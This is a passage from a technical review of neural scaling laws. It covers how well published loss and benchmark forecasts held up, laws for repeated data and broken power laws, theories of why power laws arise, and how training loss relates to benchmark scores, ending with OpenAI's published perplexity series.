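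*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed data very well, and extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, though more variable in coding and planning. The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail, but the paper notes that most runs stop long before the ceiling becomes visible. The fitted value of $A$ may therefore be much less certain than an accurate forecast over one doubling of compute suggests.

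### Comparing the forecasts

The table lists these cases alongside the earlier held-out test by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The ratio for that test is calculated as if compute were proportional to parameters times data. The ratios for reinforcement learning compare the end of a run with the point where the data used for the fit ended.

| Predicted result | Extrapolation ratio | Type of test | Outcome |
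|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, image and text models | Up to 128 | Largest runs held out | Mean error under 5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 | Fixed shortly after the run began | High accuracy, shown on a plot |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | At least 1,000 | Fixed before the run ended | Close for most groups, too high for the easiest |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla | About 200 | Model size chosen before the run | Beat Gopher |
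| Marin, largest Delphi model | 300 | Registered before the run | Loss within 0.2% |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 2 | Fit to the first half of the run | Close to the curve |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 2.8 | Fit to the first third of the run | Close to the curve |

Errors at different ratios are hard to compare. Epoch AI's constants imply that doubling the compute of a model like Chinchilla lowers its loss by only about 1%. An error of 1% would therefore be excellent at a ratio of 300, but at a ratio of 2 it would be no better than predicting no change. Ideally, papers would report the error of this simple baseline alongside their own. For training on mathematics data after pretraining, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* at least reports the absolute error in the final loss, so different forecasts from partial runs can be compared.

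### Unpublished forecasts and documented misses

Published forecasts are probably more accurate than forecasts in general, because developers have more reason to publicise a loss that matched the forecast than one that didn't. Developers may also stop a run early if it is going badly, which leaves no final loss to compare with the forecast.

Even modest selection can have a large effect. Suppose forecast errors at some scale follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3%. About a quarter of forecasts would then land within 1% of the actual result. If ten groups each made one independent forecast, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was that accurate, and people might hear only about that one. The same thing can happen inside one company that fits several formulas to its ladder.

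Publishing a forecast in advance solves this only if the developer publishes all its forecasts, including those for runs it later abandons. Developers that want to keep a forecast secret could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing it, a short code that reveals nothing useful until they release the file and others can check it against the hash.

Marin's openness reduces the problem. The project's *Selected Experiment Reports* page lists many experiments that didn't work, including several attempts to improve a model with reformatted text late in training. It also lists a method the team judged not worth using, which transfers settings between model sizes. But the team selects the entries by hand, so the page isn't a complete record. A few forecasts from one project also can't establish how often scaling laws fail elsewhere.

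Some predictions have missed, including OpenAI's for the easiest HumanEval group. OpenAI also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The crossing point in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* was also misjudged.

Marin also ran into training instability that no loss curve had predicted. Its trial runs with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters went smoothly, with lower test losses than expected, but a 32-billion-parameter model then developed repeated loss spikes. Partway through the run, Marin tightened the limits on update size and began skipping abnormal steps. When the spikes continued, it changed the architecture by adding a normalization step inside attention, and continued training from the existing model. The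 32-billion-parameter model was between the two trial models in size, so neither a short extrapolation nor a successful larger run guaranteed stable training.

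## Conditions under which scaling laws hold or break

A large run can stop resembling the small runs behind a forecast in several ways, including training instability, as in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. Bryant and Liu (2026) state in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fit applies to one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one recipe, including the method of choosing settings. All of these affect the fitted constants, so changing any of them requires a new fit. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that every training token is new, and a law in one variable assumes that nothing else limits the model.

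| Condition | Example of a failure | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | The architecture changes partway up the ladder | A jump or a change of slope at that scale |
| Same data distribution | Larger models train on better-filtered text | A mix of two curves with different floors and exponents |
| Equally good tuning | Small models are badly tuned | Too steep, so the forecast is too low |
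| Fresh data | Larger runs repeat their text | Flattens, and can eventually turn upwards |
| No other bottleneck | Models grow but the dataset doesn't | Levels off above the true floor |

Kaplan and colleagues' plot of loss against compute departs slightly from the trend where the best models go from one layer to two, so they left the one-layer models out of the fit. The trend held up better when they changed the test text, because the models' losses on other kinds of text differed from the original test loss by a roughly constant amount.

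A bottleneck can be hard to recognise because it looks like a floor. With Epoch AI's constants for the Chinchilla formula and a dataset fixed at 20 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.53 at 1 billion parameters, 2.33 at 10 billion and 2.24 at 100 billion. It levels off at 2.17, but the true floor, with unlimited parameters and data, is 1.82. Someone who varied only model size would find that a power law fits well but would estimate the floor 0.35 too high.

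### The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. Their compute law predicts that loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$ when developers divide compute $C$ optimally. They estimated that this division puts most new compute into larger models, so the number of training tokens $D$ grows only as about $C^{0.26}$. Under their data law, the lowest loss possible with $D$ tokens falls as $D^{-0.095}$, which is only about $C^{-0.025}$ when data grows at that rate. The compute law's exponent is about twice as large, so at some scale it must predict a loss below the minimum that the data law allows.

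This table calculates both from the constants printed in the paper. A PF-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.

| Compute, PF-days | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.41 |

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about $10^4$ PF-days, or $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that the scale could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction because it is very sensitive to the exponents. The paper's rounded constants put it nearer $10^5$ PF-days. They concluded that the laws must fail at or before the crossing, and conjectured that models at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

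Hoffmann and colleagues later undermined the premise by finding that tokens should grow as about $C^{0.5}$. At that rate the data limit falls as $C^{-0.048}$, almost parallel to the compute law, so any crossing moves far beyond realistic amounts of compute. The Chinchilla formula avoids the contradiction because its compute law comes from the same equation as its data term and cannot predict a loss below $E + B/D^{\beta}$.

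In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that avoiding overfitting would require data to grow as $C^{0.54}$, about twice the exponent in their allocation rule. This contradiction was a warning sign, but in hindsight it probably reflected a flaw in the rule more than a limit on language models. Training budgets have since passed the point at which they predicted their scaling laws would conflict. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used about three times as much compute. That run doesn't test their conjecture that the loss at that point approximates the entropy of natural language, because Marin used far more data than the old rule would have recommended. The loss floor of 1.69 published by Hoffmann and colleagues doesn't help settle the conjecture either, since they used different text and a different vocabulary.

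### Repeated data

Fresh text is limited, so developers increasingly train on the same text more than once. Each full pass through the text is an epoch. With $U$ unique tokens and $R$ epochs, a model trains on $D = RU$ tokens. The Chinchilla formula counts repeated tokens as if they were new.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, made the first systematic law for repetition. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In their law, a smaller amount of effective data replaces $D$:

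$$D' = U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/r}\right)\right]$$

The constant $r$, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose value. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and more repetition never raises the value above 16 fresh epochs. In an experiment that supports the four-epoch figure, a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

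"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" discounts excess parameters in the same way as repeated tokens and finds that the parameters lose value faster. It therefore recommends smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla formula suggests. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the formula recommended reached a lower loss.

Under the law fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. In their experiments, however, too many epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the formula badly underestimated the loss of those runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also reports that loss rose after too many epochs, in 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens. It points out that Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the overfitting runs before fitting their law.

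Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead keep the Chinchilla formula and add a penalty for overfitting. Their simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

A repeated token still reduces the data term, but each extra epoch also adds a penalty, which is larger for big models and small datasets. A more flexible version, in which each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the last, fitted better. The test used models trained as each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens. Each table cell gives the model size, number of epochs and resulting perplexity.

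| Law | $1 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 390 million, 8 epochs, 18.95 | 700 million, 10 epochs, 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 epochs, 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs, 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 epochs, 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs, 17.73 |

Developers who followed either older law would have doubled their compute and got a worse model. This is stronger evidence for the newer law than a better fit would be, because each law was used to choose a model and the models were then compared. But the penalty depends on how the model is trained. Using ten times the standard weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty coefficient by about 70%.

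Bryant and Liu propose a formula that also works for very small models and datasets, where the Chinchilla formula predicts an infinite loss:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss from uniform guessing. The three terms of $h$ represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. When $h$ is small and the data are plentiful, the formula is nearly the same as Chinchilla's. When $h$ is large, the loss approaches $L_0$ but can't exceed it. $L$ is the lowest validation loss during training, before overfitting raises it, so the overfitting term depends on $N$ and $U$ but not on the number of epochs.

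Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of runs. Four were their own, covering images, physics and simple stories, and five were published language-model ladders. They ran two tests on each set, one holding out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute and the other holding out the runs with the most unique data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. For the highest-compute runs from Muennighoff and colleagues, its typical error was about 6%, compared with 8% for the Muennighoff law and 9% for the Chinchilla formula. For the Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula.

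The two exceptions were predicting handwritten-digit results at the largest dataset size and predicting the highest-compute runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. On TinyStories, Bryant and Liu's formula had an error of about 18%, compared with 8% for the Muennighoff law. This failure is notable because those runs used repeated text, which the formula was designed to handle. The reported significance levels come from resampling the same runs 200 times, so they show that the ranking is stable within each dataset, but not that it would hold on a new one. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) generally got better fits from a formula with an explicit penalty for repeated epochs than from Bryant and Liu's, so the best form is still unsettled.

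Researchers have also disagreed about whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained pairs of models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one with repeats and one without. The extra loss from repetition depended on

$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ includes the vocabulary tables. It was about $0.020\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte (the loss restated per byte of text). For 300 million parameters and 1.5 billion unique tokens, that comes to 0.012 at four epochs and 0.066 at sixteen.

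The studies disagree because they held different things fixed. With the same number of unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, but it barely changed when unique data grew in proportion to model size.

Chai and Xiong also estimate that every fixed dataset has a point beyond which more compute only raises the loss. For 500 million tokens, they estimate that point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues still found improvement at 2.2 billion parameters with the same number of unique tokens, though they used different text and a different training recipe. Their model was trained on only 0.7 tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's estimate covers models with at least five tokens per parameter, so it may not apply to much larger models.

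Even a correct count of epochs isn't enough to predict the loss, because the timing of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong kept the number of unique tokens and repeats the same, but raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte by repeating each part of the dataset several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out.

### Breaks in the curve

When a condition fails at a particular scale, a single power law no longer describes the whole curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

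$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,q_1(x)\,q_2(x)\cdots q_n(x), \qquad q_i(x) = \left[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here $y$ is the error or another measure of performance, $x$ is the scale, $a$ is the limit and $c_0$ is the first exponent. Each of the $n$ breaks has its own factor $q_i$, in which $d_i$ is where the break happens, $c_i$ is how much the exponent changes, and $f_i$ is how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. A sufficiently negative $c_i$ makes the curve turn upwards, so the formula can also describe double descent, where test error rises for a while as scale grows and then falls again.

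Runs from before a break may not reveal it, because the factor $q_1$ is almost exactly 1 when $x$ is much smaller than $d_1$, whatever the values of $c_1$ and $f_1$. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.05 at $x = d_1$, with $f_1 = 0.25$. At a tenth of that scale, the break changes the reducible loss by less than 0.001%, which no experiment could detect. At 100 times that scale, the reducible loss is 58% higher than the early curve predicts. A more gradual break, with $f_1 = 1$, changes the reducible loss by about 1% at a tenth of the scale, but that is no larger than typical variation between random seeds, and a slightly different fitted floor or exponent could hide it.

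Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. Theirs gave the best predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula did so on 14% and 10%. In most of these tests the fitted points included the region around a break, so the results show that the formula can extrapolate well after a break has begun to appear, but not that it can predict one in advance. A good fit alone is also weak evidence, because with enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve.

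In Bryant and Liu's tests, a power law with two breaks predicted the highest-compute runs less accurately than the Chinchilla formula on all five published language-model ladders. But they fitted it to a single measure of scale, which doesn't distinguish parameters from data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls extrapolations from broken power laws inherently uncertain, though often reasonably accurate.

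A simpler alternative adds a second power law to the first. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses $L = a + bC^{-c} + eC^{-f}$ to compare optimizers. The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two, so the curve flattens. Here too, the slower term is hard to estimate from small runs if it contributes little to their loss.

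### Why power laws arise

A theory that predicted the exponent, or the scale at which the power law ends, could help where training runs can't. There are three main explanations for the power law.

Zhao and Ren derive a scaling law from the geometry of the data. An image or a passage of text has many coordinates, but realistic examples may vary in only $d$ independent ways and so lie on a $d$-dimensional surface called a manifold. They assume that a model uses its $N$ parameters to divide this surface into about $N$ cells. Halving the width of every cell takes $2^d$ times as many cells, so the width falls as $N^{-1/d}$. If the function the model has to learn is smooth, the model's error within each cell shrinks with the width, and the excess loss can fall as $N^{-2/d}$.

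Predicting an exponent this way requires measuring $d$ independently. Calculating $d$ from published exponents instead gives about 26 dimensions for the parameter exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, and about 6 for the 0.348 in Epoch AI's refit. That difference probably has more to do with whether the fit includes a floor on the loss than with the text. The derivation also gives only an upper bound on the error, so a network that reuses its parameters efficiently could improve faster.

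Zhao and Ren's feature model is based on another explanation, that networks learn common skills or facts before rare ones. To predict the scaling exponent this way, researchers would need to measure how quickly the frequency and importance of skills fall with rank, but nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text.

The third explanation is superposition, in which features interfere with each other because they have to share too few dimensions. The average squared overlap between random directions in $m$ dimensions is $1/m$, so wider networks have less interference even if the features' frequencies don't follow a power law. Width grows as the cube root of the parameter count when width and depth grow in proportion. If excess loss were proportional to the overlap, the exponent for parameters would then be 1/3, which is close to Epoch AI's 0.348. But the directions in real networks aren't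 random, and this is a single match with a number that was already known.

A good fit to a power law is not enough to show which of these explanations is correct. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained small transformers to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes in which every pair had the same chance of being connected. Neither the graph nor the walks had power-law structure, but the loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

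Ordinary statistics explains part of this. A program that only counted how often each node follows another would have an excess loss proportional to $1/D$, because its estimates get more accurate as it sees more steps. A scaling law therefore does not require power laws in the data, though they could still cause the much smaller exponents found for language.

The most direct attempt to predict an exponent is *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which uses two measurable properties of text. Correlations between tokens get weaker with distance, falling roughly as $n^{-k}$ for tokens $n$ places apart. In a dataset of $D$ tokens, random sampling error is about $D^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2k)}$. The other property is how much extra context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous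 $n$, approaches its limit as $n^{-g}$. Substituting the longest usable distance for $n$ gives

$$L - E \propto D^{-g/(2k)}$$

For TinyStories, $g = 0.325$ and $k = 0.88$ give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, $g = 0.265$ and $k = 0.94$ give 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of models trained on increasing amounts of data.

This is a real prediction because neither property comes from the curve of loss against data, but it can't be made entirely in advance because the researchers estimated $g$ from the losses of trained models, using their largest dataset. The theory also assumes that models quickly learn to use all the context within the detectable distance, and it covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance. In the experiments, the detectable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models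 process far longer texts.

The theory predicts that its power law should end when the usable distance reaches the longest text the model can process. It may also predict a break in the power law. In WikiText, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once models have enough data to use longer context. Confirming that change in larger training runs would be strong evidence for the theory.

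The uncertainty is still large for forecasting. The WikiText exponent has a standard error of 0.025, so the share of reducible loss left after a thousandfold increase in data could range from 32% to 45% within one standard error of the estimate. Researchers would still have to fit the loss floor and the multiplier to training runs.

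## From training loss to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over every token of a test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular task. A loss forecast is therefore not enough to predict how many exam questions a model will answer correctly. To forecast a benchmark score, developers usually need a second relation, from loss to score, which is much less regular than the scaling law for loss.

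### The two-step forecast

In the first step, researchers use an ordinary scaling law to predict the planned model's loss. In the second step they plot benchmark score against loss for models that already exist, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the score at the predicted loss. A common form of the curve is

$$Q(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the share of correct answers, $b$ is the score from guessing, and $a + b$ is the highest score a model can reach. $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between $b$ and $a + b$, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

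For the loss in this method, many researchers use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the benchmark's correct answers, rather than the loss on general text. This loss can fall before the score improves. A small model may pick the right answer no more often than chance and still give it a higher probability than an even smaller model does, so researchers can use both models to fit the first curve.

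An error in the predicted loss matters most when the planned model falls near the middle of the S-curve. On a hypothetical four-option test with $b = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$ and $k = 8$, a loss prediction that is off by 0.05 nats shifts the forecast score by about 7 percentage points near the midpoint. At a loss half a nat lower, where the score is about 99%, the same error shifts it by about half a point. The second curve also has to be fitted to models that have begun to score above chance, because $L_0$ can't be located from chance-level scores alone.

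### Llama 3's forecast

Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a ladder from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta trained several sizes at each budget and kept the compute-optimal ones for the forecast. The extrapolation ratio was 3,800, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude (Meta rounds this to four).

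The worked example is ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Meta first used only the ladder models to fit a straight line, with no floor, relating the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers to training compute. It then added models from its older Llama 2 family to fit the S-shaped curve. The largest of these had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so the second step required much less extrapolation than the first.

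The Llama 2 models were trained on a different data mixture and used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Putting them on the same curve assumes that models with the same loss on the answers have the same accuracy, whatever their training data. Later work gives some reason to doubt this.

Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final result, but it shows the error on a plot without giving a number. ARC Challenge was also fairly easy to predict. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9%, so a forecast that the larger model would match the smaller one would have been off by about 2 points. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would have been a harder test, since the three fine-tuned Llama 3 models scored 33%, 47% and 51% on it.

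### Forecasting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that going through loss makes forecasts worse. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and scored the models on twelve benchmarks. Their formula goes straight from compute to score:

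$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale $Q$ so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 used almost the same formula.

They fitted each method to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over benchmarks.

| Method | Mean error on larger runs | Typical error on fitted runs |
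|---|---|---|
| Direct, formula above | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Direct, power law with one break | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding, in which the second step amplifies errors from the first. They add that the two-step methods often fit the smaller runs better but still extrapolate worse. On average, however, both two-step methods fit the smaller runs worse in their results, so a poorly shaped curve may account for some of the gap in extrapolation.

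The comparison probably leaves out some of the harder benchmarks. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

A ratio of 6.7 is also far smaller than Llama 3's 3,800. The direct formula needs models that can already do part of the task. Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, whereas the two-step method can still use the loss from such runs. The result therefore favours direct forecasts for short extrapolations on tasks where the smaller models already score clearly above chance, but leaves open which method is better for long extrapolations.

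The training data limit both methods. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated the experiment on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. More compute would not have raised those scores much, because C4 contains little code or mathematics.

### How the metric shapes the trend

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, its expected score is $p^{10}$.

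| Accuracy per token | Score on ten-token answers | Score on fifty-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

When accuracy per token improves steadily across a series of models, the same models' score on fifty-token answers stays near zero until per-token accuracy reaches 0.9, then rises sharply.

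Taking logarithms removes the distortion, because $\log p^{n} = n \log p$. If $-\log p$ falls as a power law in compute, so does the negative logarithm of the whole-answer score $p^{n}$, with the same exponent and a multiplier $n$ times as large. This may be part of why the direct formula works on tasks that require an exact answer. In practice errors aren't independent, since one wrong token often leads to more.

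The size of the test matters too. If answers are ten tokens long, a model with a 0.5 chance of getting each token right has about a 91% chance of answering every question wrong on a 100-question test. The plotted curve then starts at zero, which has no logarithm, and the researcher can't tell a model that is slowly improving from one that isn't.

Multiple-choice tests also distort the trend, because a model gets credit only if it assigns the right answer a higher probability than every other option. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 4%, while the probability of a wrong answer rises from 2% to 5%. The loss on the right answer falls by 1.4 nats, a large improvement, but the model still gets the question wrong.

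Even on general text, one model can have a lower loss than another without being right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident new model will have a higher perplexity than the old one unless its accuracy rises enough to match the increase in confidence. In an invented example with two possible outcomes, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

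### The dispute over abrupt abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which models below a certain scale score near chance and larger ones do much better. They called such abilities emergent. If emergence is real in the strong sense, no curve fitted to small models' scores can predict what a large one will be able to do.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) answered that the metric can create the jump. In the ten-token example, the model improves gradually, and a metric that gives partial credit would show this.

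Changing the metric doesn't smooth out every jump, though. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept that a different metric sometimes helps, but cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) on improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent". In their review of the field, Krajewski and colleagues list both jumps that are artifacts of a threshold in the metric and real breaks that occur when the loss passes a certain level.

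The choice of metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but it may not explain every jump, so each task needs its own check. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it can be converted into the score that matters. For ten-token answers, anyone who can predict accuracy per token can raise it to the tenth power to get the score. Nobody has such a formula for tasks like finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program. Whatever causes the jump, a user who needs the whole answer to be right still experiences the change from 3% to 90%.

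A real break in benchmark scores at a certain loss would not rule out a two-step forecast, because the S-shaped curve already has a midpoint $L_0$. But someone has to train a model past the break to locate it.

Average scores can also hide sudden changes on individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that in OpenAI's GPT-4 tests, performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale while the average improved smoothly. If models go from failing to solving each problem suddenly, but at a different scale for each one, the total score still rises gradually. A smooth benchmark curve therefore doesn't show that the underlying abilities develop gradually.

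### Tasks that get worse, and how common they are

On some tasks larger models do worse, a pattern McKenzie and colleagues (2023) studied under the name inverse scaling. If scores later recover, the curve is U-shaped. This happened on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. Scores fell as models' answers increasingly reflected how the bet had turned out, then recovered with GPT-4, which didn't make this mistake. An S-shaped curve can't fit this pattern because it either only rises or only falls.

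These cases might have been curiosities. To find out, Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had proposed that scores follow a straight line once the loss $L$ is transformed:

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed this pattern closely. Scores on the others fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. These irregular tasks included well-known benchmarks.

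The 39% rate applies to straight-line laws in one set of models. Tasks whose scores jump count as failures here because an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate, but such a curve might still fit them. Some tasks may also seem to have no trend only because the models cover too narrow a range of losses. In a second study, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, using models that covered a narrow range. The trend was clearer in the models of Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range.

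The more worrying result is that small changes of setup can reverse a conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, and changed only the text used to measure the loss:

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Both training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
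| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models' answers are the same in both columns. The columns probably differ because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 doesn't. A model that reaches a given loss on code without much training on code is probably stronger overall, so at equal loss it does better on other tasks.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trend in scores differed between two studies in more than its slope. Scores fluctuated as scale increased in the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean scaling law in those of Magnusson and colleagues. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer options.

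*LLMs on the Line* (2025), by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, gives a more hopeful result. They found that the training data determine how loss on one dataset translates into loss on another, so models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite three earlier studies that also suggest that models of different sizes, trained on different numbers of tokens, tend to perform alike if they reach the same loss.

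This finding is compatible with most of the reversals, which came from changing the training data or the text used to measure the loss. Changing the number of answer options changes the test, so that isn't a counterexample either. The finding does make a second step fitted to a single data mixture look safer than one fitted to several, so adding Llama 2 models to the Llama 3 forecast was a risk. The curve relating loss to score may not have a simple shape, since two models with equal loss can have equal scores even on a task where scores first fall and then rise as loss decreases.

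### Letting a network learn the curve

If no single formula suits every task, a program could learn the shapes of accuracy curves from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small transformer called NeuNeu to do this. It predicts a range for a model's later accuracy from the accuracies measured so far in its training run, the amounts of compute between those measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of test text.

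The individual probabilities are included because averaging loses information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts some tokens very well and the rest very badly.

Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The runs covered 24 datasets and models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that maps loss to score. The curve had the advantage of using the true future loss, so this comparison tested only that second step. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two training setups would end up ahead 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the curve.

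Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the network with less information. They list errors for ten standard benchmarks, and the averages over those ten are:

| Method | Mean error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, given the true loss | 3.6 |
| Network with past accuracies and average token probabilities | 2.8 |
| Network with past accuracies only | 2.1 |
| NeuNeu, with individual token probabilities | 1.8 |

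Most of the improvement over the S-shaped curve therefore comes from using information about how the run has gone so far. The individual token probabilities, which Hu and colleagues emphasize, add a little, and using the averages instead did worse than using no loss information at all.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the S-shaped curve. Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task across many datasets and then applied it to new ones. Its error was about four times larger on model families with different data and architectures, as one would expect given what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. A developer with a single recipe would instead fit the curve to its own ladder. NeuNeu also can't forecast a run that hasn't started, and when it predicts from the first fifth of a run, the extrapolation ratio is at most 5.

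### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models, which are its models before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The losses are measured on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company keeps out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he argues that loss tracks a model's general ability better than benchmarks do, since benchmarks go out of date. He also proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

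| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
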